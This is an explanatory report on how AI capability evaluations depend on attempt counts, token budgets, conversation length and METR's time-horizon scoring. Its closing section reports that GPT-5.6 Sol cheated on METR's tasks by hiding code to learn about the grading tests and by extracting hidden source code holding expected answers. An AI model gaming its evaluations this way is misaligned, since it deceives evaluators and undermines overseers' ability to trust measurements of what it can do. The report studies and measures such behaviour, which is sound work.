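The tuned model scores almost ten times higher on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 18 attempts. Which stage looks more capable depends on the number of attempts. A customer who needs the first answer to be right is better served by the tuned model. At 64 attempts, the base model produces about three correct answers and 61 wrong ones per problem. An attacker who can safely test whether code breaks into a system could pick out the correct answers.

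The example also shows how hard it is to tell problems the tuned model never solves from those it rarely solves. If it had a 0.001 chance per attempt of solving each of the other 40 problems, its score would be about 62% instead of 60% at 64 attempts, and about 99% at 4,096 attempts.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports crossovers like this in real models. It compares base models with tuned versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The tuned models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, tuning raised a model's single-attempt score on its training problems from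 26.1% to 42.5%, while its score at 256 attempts steadily fell.

They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has but narrows the range of problems it can solve. In contrast, the model they tested that was trained by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts.

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand. They looked at 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution to 24. On harder competition problems, they found sound solutions to five of six, not counting an ambiguous case. These samples are small, but lucky guesses are also an unlikely explanation for the programming results,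 where an answer must pass a whole set of tests.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked reasoning on a much larger scale by having another language model judge it. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a tuned 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The result depends on the judge's reliability, which they confirmed with manual checks.

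They also give a mathematical reason why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the smaller chance that faulty reasoning does, and *p* the share of attempts with sound reasoning. The average reward is *p*α + (1 − *p*)β. Attempts with sound reasoning average (1 − *p*)(α − β) more than this and those with faulty reasoning average *p*(α − β) less, so training should increase the share of sound reasoning. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a model could increase that share by repeating good reasoning it already produced occasionally.

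Other researchers replied that the tuned models had not been trained enough. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested ProRL-1.5B, a model trained for longer, and other public models, and also checked whether the published crossovers were larger than chance would produce. Scores at neighbouring values of *k* reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each value can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead calculated the difference between the models on each problem and drew a confidence band around the whole curve. A crossover counted only if the tuned model was clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one.

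Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for multiple comparisons. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as main examples. However, Yang used different problems, and failing to confirm a crossover does not rule one out.

The token limit could determine whether the base and tuned models' curves crossed. A base model often writes longer answers than its tuned version, so a tight limit cuts off more of them, and unfinished answers count as wrong. On one set of 1,000 problems, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of those from the tuned model, DeepScaleR, and the curves did not cross. At about 16,000 tokens they crossed, but not clearly enough to rule out chance. At about 32,000, the limit cut off only 5.6% of the base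 model's answers and 0.4% of DeepScaleR's, and the crossover was statistically clear.

Yang then used the longest limit on 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 attempts at each. DeepScaleR and ProRL, which both have 1.5 billion parameters, fell behind their base model between about 11 and 63 attempts, so longer training had not prevented a crossover. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. They might still fall behind with more attempts, since four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model tuned with reinforcement learning in a separate experiment fell behind their base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

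The losses came from a small group of problems. The base model solved two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL succeeded in 105 attempts on one and in none on the other. Yang found that tuning improved results on hard problems on average, but that on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, the tuned model kept giving the same wrong answer. A model can therefore improve on most hard problems and still score below its base model at large *k*.

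Several other results from 2026 count against the view that reinforcement learning can only narrow a model's range. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, even when the overall score at 256 attempts fell. The base model may have been able to solve some of these with more attempts, because a problem with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt will go unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time. But training only on the hardest group of problems raised the overall score at 256 attempts above the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts across three model families. Its method includes guidance from a teacher model, so some of the new ability may have come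 from the teacher, as in distillation.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, argue that training only makes existing knowledge easier to use. They found that planted reasoning mistakes were no easier to detect from the model's internal activity late in training than early on. Yet their model's score rose both at one attempt, from 58.0% to 61.3%, and at 256 attempts, from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high starting score as proof that the knowledge was already there, but although it shows that the base model could solve most of the problems, it does not explain the increase. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in training and clearly present by the end, and interprets them as new behaviour.

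Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving existing skills can bring previously unsolvable problems within reach, because errors compound over a long solution. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but for anyone judging what it could be used for, solving problems it almost never solved before is a new ability in practice.

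The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model score lower than its base version when both are allowed many attempts, at least among small models, but this depends on the training method and the test conditions. Most of these studies used mathematics problems and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in a leading developer's largest models.

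### What to report about each stage

A report that gives scores for several stages should say what training separates them. "Helpful-only" is too vague, because it could mean that the developer stopped before safety training or that it removed the refusals afterwards. The report should also name the checkpoint each version came from. OpenAI's study and model card for gpt-oss used slightly different checkpoints, so Wallace and colleagues warned that the numbers were not exactly comparable.

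For task-specific fine-tuning, readers need to know what kinds of data and how much computing the developer used, so they can judge who else could do the same. The developer can describe both without publishing instructions for repeating the training. Readers also need to know whether the training data overlapped with the test. OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version of gpt-oss on the high-school and college-level challenges, so it gave no scores for those. The training data did not include the professional-level challenges.

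The report should give the number of refusals for each stage and task, the score with refusals counted as failures, and the score with refusals excluded. It should also state how the graders treated a refusal that included a useful answer.

Developers should test each stage on the same tasks, with the same harness, number of attempts and token limit. They should also report the share of answers cut off by the limit, since an equal limit can affect one stage much more than another. When comparing a base model with a tuned one, they should give scores for one attempt and for several larger numbers of attempts, up to as many as a determined user could make. They should also publish the number of successes on each problem where they can do so safely. An average would have hidden the competition problem that ProRL's base model solved 14 times and its tuned model never solved.

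## The UK AI Security Institute's budget experiments: how interaction length changes the score

In Yang's tests of small mathematics models, the token limit helped determine whether a base model overtook its tuned version. AISI has studied how such limits affect leading commercial models, mostly on long tasks that a model carries out alone with tools. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular each tested models on some of its own private cybersecurity tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method to fit the long runs into the models' context windows.

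Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The newer models, released in November 2025, kept improving at large budgets, while older ones gained less. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the gain that took 1 million extra tokens per attempt at a budget of 1 million took 25 million extra at a budget of 25 million. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but testing becomes expensive because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each.

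The budget mattered even more on AISI's 32-step simulated attack, "The Last Ones". According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 10 million would therefore have recorded no completions, even for the Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints that finished the attack with up to 100 million. The number of completed steps changed more gradually with the budget. Of five models tested, three were still completing more steps on average as they approached the largest budget, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

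### Results by field

Those five results come from a broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at AISI, tested three successive Claude Opus models and three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series on five benchmarks, using the same simple harness. They added AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

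In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task. The harness summarised earlier work whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, and a model could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues then compared the scores at their new token limits with the scores at the limits that published evaluations typically use:

| Field | Benchmark | Typical token budget | New token budget | Average gain |
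|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Medicine | HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

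The two large gains are uncertain. The paper gives margins of ±10 to 11 points for them, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a single problem changes the score by about eight points.

The small gain on Terminal-Bench depends on the starting point. The benchmark's leaderboard limits time rather than tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated that its time limits correspond to between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens. They measured the gain from 7.3 million. AISI, apparently describing the same research, measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million and reported an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. Both results can be correct if most of the improvement came before 7.3 million tokens.

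AISI doesn't say whether its percentages are relative gains or percentage points, but they are probably relative. It also reports a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, including Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on that exam rose by 11.9 points in total between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so the gain after the first million tokens can't have been 22 points. On FrontierMath, the average score rose from about 51% to 62.5% at the new limit, a gain of 11.7 percentage points, or about 23% in relative terms.

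AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. This would explain why scores on HealthBench stopped rising early. It doesn't fully explain the 8.3-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools and weren't told whether their answers were right.

### Retries with and without feedback

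Part of the improvement came from letting models submit more than one answer. In half of the attempts, the model learned only that the harness had saved its answer. In the other half, it learned whether the answer was correct, or received a partial score on HealthBench, and the attempt ended after a fully correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the success rate rose after the first submission:

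| Benchmark | Gain from retries without feedback | Gain from retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, feedback lets a model keep guessing until the evaluator confirms the answer, but few users with an expert-level question have someone who can do that. In programming, tests may provide the same confirmation, and attackers can often see whether they have broken into a system. Results with feedback are therefore more relevant to programming and cyberattacks than to open-ended advice.

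The scores without feedback also overstate what a user would get. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Like pass@k, this assumes someone can pick out the good answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. A product claim should be based on the model's final answer.

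Evaluators can also divide the same number of tokens among several fresh attempts. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens among ten attempts and accepting any success raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was only 2.8 points. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. A token budget, such as ten million tokens, therefore doesn't fully describe a test unless the report also gives the number of attempts.

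### Newer models at a fixed budget

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks, including harder ones, and on most benchmarks solved them more consistently. A small fixed token budget can hide much of this progress. Suppose an older model gets stuck after one million tokens, while a newer one is still making progress at 2.5 million. Stopping the test at 2.5 million doesn't change the older model's result, but it may cut off the newer model just before it finds a solution.

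AISI expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the leading models' estimated horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Long tasks are the first to exceed a fixed token budget. AISI took 289 cyber and software tasks, including 211 from METR, and compared the time each takes a person with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. It concluded that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures are rough, and they don't fit well with AISI's formula, in which the number of tokens grows in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and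 1.0. Even with a power of 1.0, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while the rough figures imply roughly 1,000 times as many.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours, so unless the institute has since added longer ones, the 14-hour estimate is partly an extrapolation.

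Newer models make better use of extra tokens on some benchmarks but not all. McFadyen and colleagues found that the gain from each tenfold increase in token budget was clearly larger for newer models on AISI's cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. They found little or no such pattern on the other three benchmarks they compared. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

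### The case for a limit of 2.5 million tokens

Despite these findings, AISI has kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its narrow cyber suite, a collection of short and medium-length security tasks. The fixed limit lets it compare new models with older results. AISI wrote in May that without the limit, success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate.

Even with this limit, the best models have little room left to improve their scores. Mythos Preview succeeded within it on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert over eight hours. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them within the limit but failed some attempts at the sixth. It succeeded every time when AISI removed the limit, so those failures were due to the budget rather than a lack of ability.

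Newer models can do more work with the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on the 27 cyber tasks that all of them could solve. According to their fitted trend, the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. This is a real improvement and saves customers money, but it means that a rising score at 2.5 million tokens partly reflects greater efficiency on tasks that older models could already solve.

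The fixed limit is useful for tracking change over time, but it is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because an attacker can use a larger budget. AISI acknowledges that its limit and simple harness understate what models can do. It now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. An evaluator can publish the score at the old limit for comparison and the score at a much larger limit for the safety decision.

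### Reading a curve of success against budget

An evaluator can plot success rate against token budget from one set of long runs by recording how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded in each run. The success rate at any budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by that point, so runs of 50 million tokens also provide results for a budget of 2.5 million. These results may differ slightly from those of a separate test at the smaller limit if the model knows its budget and plans accordingly.

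The curve can never fall, because a success still counts whatever the model does afterwards. It therefore can't show whether a model spoils its work by continuing, as the HealthBench models did.

The reason each failed run ended also matters. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 runs, each limited to 10 million tokens. The model succeeds in 40, gives a final wrong answer in 25 and reaches the limit in 35. Its score is 40%, but with a larger budget it could be anywhere from 40% to 75%. If only two runs had reached the limit, the range would be 40% to 42%, and the failures would be much better evidence of what the model can't do in that harness.

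In McFadyen and colleagues' tests with feedback, the token limit ended about 39% of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench but only 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The harness ended the other failed attempts because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. A larger token budget would not have helped those attempts, although a different harness might have.

A score that is still rising at the limit is only a lower bound, as OpenAI recommends calling it. To decide whether a curve was still rising, McFadyen and colleagues calculated

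g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

which estimates the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens. They treated a curve as having levelled off if *g* was below one percentage point. By this measure, all ten models they compared on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But *g* exceeds one point if the score rises by just 0.3 points during the last doubling. With 71 tasks and five runs at each, two late successes would be enough. On "The Last Ones", one extra step in one of the five runs would be enough. A report should therefore say how steeply the curve is rising as well as whether it is rising.

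Two models can change places as the budget grows. In the following invented example, tokens cost $1 per million, successful runs finish after exactly 1, 5 or 25 million tokens, and failed runs use the whole budget:

| Budget per attempt | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate | Model A's cost per success | Model B's cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 30% | 2% | $3.33 | $50.00 |
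| 5 million tokens | 40% | 35% | $9.50 | $14.06 |
| 25 million tokens | 42% | 70% | $37.62 | $25.60 |

Model A leads at 5 million tokens, but model B leads by 28 percentage points at 25 million. Testing only at 5 million tokens would rank them correctly for a customer with that budget but wrongly for a well-funded attacker.

The cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. With a budget of 25 million tokens, model B uses only 17.92 million on average because some runs succeed early, so its cost per success is $17.92 / 0.70 = $25.60. As the budget grows, model B's cost per success first falls and then rises. Very small budgets waste money on attempts that have almost no chance of succeeding, while large budgets make failed attempts expensive. AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on difficult tasks, and AISI suggests looking for the lowest point when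 choosing a budget.

That point is a sensible guide for a customer but can mislead in a safety test. Of the budgets in the example, model B is cheapest at 5 million tokens, but it succeeds half as often there as at 25 million. The average cost also doesn't show which tasks a model solves. Model A has the lowest cost in the table, $3.33, but it may solve the same easy tasks each time, in which case no number of attempts would solve the rest.

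Readers often can't make any of these checks. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks, including model cards and leaderboards, and found no token limit reported in 42 of them.

### Long conversations with a user

In AISI's experiments, the model receives the whole task at the start and then works alone. In a long conversation, the user may add requirements one at a time, and the model's early guesses remain in the context while it answers later messages. A model can do worse in such a conversation even when it has plenty of tokens left.

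Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on about 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. They divided each instruction into small pieces, and another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. They simulated ten conversations for each instruction and compared the results with those from giving the full instruction at once.

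Scores fell by an average of 39%, a relative drop calculated separately for each model and task before averaging. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 in programming (24 points, or 25%) and from 26.5 to 13.3 in summarising (13 points, or 50%). Elsewhere Laban and colleagues describe the overall drop as 25 points, from 90% to 65%. When they gave the model all the pieces in a single message, it kept about 95% of its original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

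For each instruction, they also calculated the 90th percentile of the ten scores to measure what the model could do in a good conversation. This fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models could often still do the task, but their results depended much more on how the conversation went. A developer who reported the best of ten conversations would therefore hide most of the problem. Minimizing the models' random variation didn't solve it either. A gap of about 30 points remained for the two models tested this way.

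The simulated users always supplied all the necessary information eventually, and the conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, which probably made the loss look smaller than in real use. Real users rarely reveal a request in so many small pieces, but in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction into just two pieces caused the same problem.

Newer models still have the problem, though it is somewhat smaller. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team tested newer models, the average drop was 33%, down from 39%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same kind of test on five models. The smallest loss was 13.7 points, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the largest 22.4 points, for the much smaller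 Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the best score with full instructions but lost more than Luna when the instructions came in pieces. Li and colleagues limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which may have affected some models more than others.

Part of the loss comes from the models' own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that scores on divided arithmetic problems partly recovered when the researchers removed those replies from the context. Li and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0% to 57.7%, because the replacement helped in some conversations and hurt in others. On pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Programming scores fell by 13 points on average, presumably because the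 earlier replies contained useful code. In a smaller comparison, replacements as long as the original replies had almost the same effect as the single word, so the shorter context can't explain the effect.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this a lack of capability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the model misunderstands what the user wants but its underlying ability is intact. *Found in Conversation* (2026) partly supports this view. It trained five small open models to wait until they had enough information, using as examples answers the models had given when instructions were complete, and this largely closed the gap. The modest fall in Laban and colleagues' best-case scores also fits this view.

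On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% with a complete instruction from the start, 59.1% when the information came in pieces, and 76.6% when it came in pieces and the user repeated all of it at the end. Customers get the weaker performance in conversation whatever its cause, so a product claim about a conversational assistant needs results from conversations. A low score in conversation is weak support for a rule-out claim, because an attacker can put everything into one message.

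Other tests cover conversations in which the user keeps asking for more work. In the eight-turn programming conversations of *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models broke previously correct program behaviour on 40% to 73% of tasks. Five of the six lost the most at the second or third turn, and later turns rarely repaired the damage. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on editing documents over 20 interactions. The documents degraded by 50% on average, and by 25% even with the leading models, but 17 of the 19 models handled Python files without loss. Scores after two interactions did not always predict scores after 20, so a short test could not replace the long one.

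The length of a conversation can also change a ranking. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on patients' real questions, Claude Haiku scored 72.3 out of 100 on the first question and GPT-4o scored 58.2. By the third, Claude Haiku had fallen to 47.3 and GPT-4o to 50.2. The later questions may have been harder, and the test can't rule this out because it doesn't repeat the same task in a shorter form, as Laban and colleagues did. But both models faced the same kind of conversation, and a clinic that expected follow-up questions but relied on the first-question scores would have chosen the model that did slightly worse on the third.

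## METR's time horizons: comparing results when tasks and scoring change

AISI's time horizons for cyber tasks follow a measure that METR proposed in March 2025 and applies mostly to software work. METR's main figure is the 50% horizon, the task length at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's chart of these horizons the most famous in AI. During 2026, METR changed the tasks, the software that runs them and the way it fits its curves, so it has published different horizons for the same model.

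### From human working times to a horizon

The suite METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it relies mainly on experts' estimates.

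Each model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and every attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rates, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. The formula that METR (2026) gave in a March note on its statistical methods can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person. METR chooses *h* and β separately for each model to match its results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is

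h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If *h* is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes when β is 0.6 and three hours when β is 1. METR calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples groups of similar tasks, then individual tasks, then attempts.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't show how many tokens they use, though METR limits the tokens in each run and checks afterwards whether the limit was high enough. The people METR times are new to the work, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

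The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying a failed task would often lead to another failure.

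### The new tasks and software of January 2026

In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. A week later, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the estimate to 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It generally removed or revised tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. It also replaced its own evaluation software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which AISI developed. It re-tested 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the old suite, including these:

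| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Mixing the two columns can reverse a ranking. METR did not re-test Claude Opus 4.1, so its only value is 114 minutes on the old suite. This is slightly below o3's new value of 121 minutes, but Opus 4.1 was 20 minutes ahead on the old suite. o3's apparent lead therefore comes entirely from the change of suite, although the intervals overlap so much that the old lead is only weak evidence that Opus 4.1 is better.

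METR also checked how much of the change came from the software by comparing five models' results on the old tasks in Vivaria and Inspect. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect, so its overall rise came from the new tasks or from chance variation between runs. o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, and a task-by-task comparison of its scores confirmed that it did better in Vivaria. On the new suite, however, each of the three models that METR ran in both programs had nearly the same horizon in both.

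The new suite also made progress look faster. Older models' horizons mostly fell and recent models' rose, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite an improvement but accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

### The March correction and the two success rates

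On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The calculation had penalized high values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer tasks, so removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart less than two weeks earlier. Aigazine, a news site, reported its horizon as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. Two days after the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave it as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the specific number literally. Both estimates belong to Time Horizon 1.1, because METR did not change the version number when it corrected the mistake. Citations of horizons from this series therefore need the estimate's date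 as well as its version.

The correction generally raised the 80% horizons. The 50% and 80% horizons can move in opposite directions because both come from a single fitted curve. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes was a success. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which raised its estimates for long tasks. Readers who saw only the 50% horizon would think the improved results came from a weaker model.

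Publishing both figures lets readers see how steep the curve is, but the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Of the curves METR tested, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting.

Many customers need much higher reliability than 80%, but METR says it can't estimate a 99% horizon with the current tasks. It would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

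### Why the upper end is uncertain

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite. METR has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. None takes longer than 30 hours. As Lee explains, METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't in order to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it hard to set an upper bound.

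With so few long tasks, a small change in the success rate can greatly change the horizon. Suppose β is 0.6, close to the value for Opus 4.6. A model that succeeds on 60% of ten-hour tasks then has a 50% horizon of about 20 hours. If it succeeds on 70% of them, the horizon is 41 hours, and if it succeeds on 80%, the horizon is 101 hours. A success rate of 70% on 31 tasks can have a standard error of about eight percentage points, so chance alone could double or halve the estimate. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

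The choice of tasks also affects the horizon. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a small group of machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had failed on every attempt and Opus 4.6 completed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range that contained the leading models' horizons during 2025.

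The human times are also uncertain, and errors in them could make horizons too high or too low. METR found that 80% of its estimated times were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are the most likely to have overestimated times, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. But METR leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so uncertainty about human times affects the trend much less than it affects any one model's horizon. By comparison, the January change of tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth.

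Even exact time horizons would be hard to compare across the whole range of task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

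### How cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

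METR calculated the 50% horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The last two far exceed the length of the longest task in the suite, so they depend on extrapolating the curve beyond the data. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

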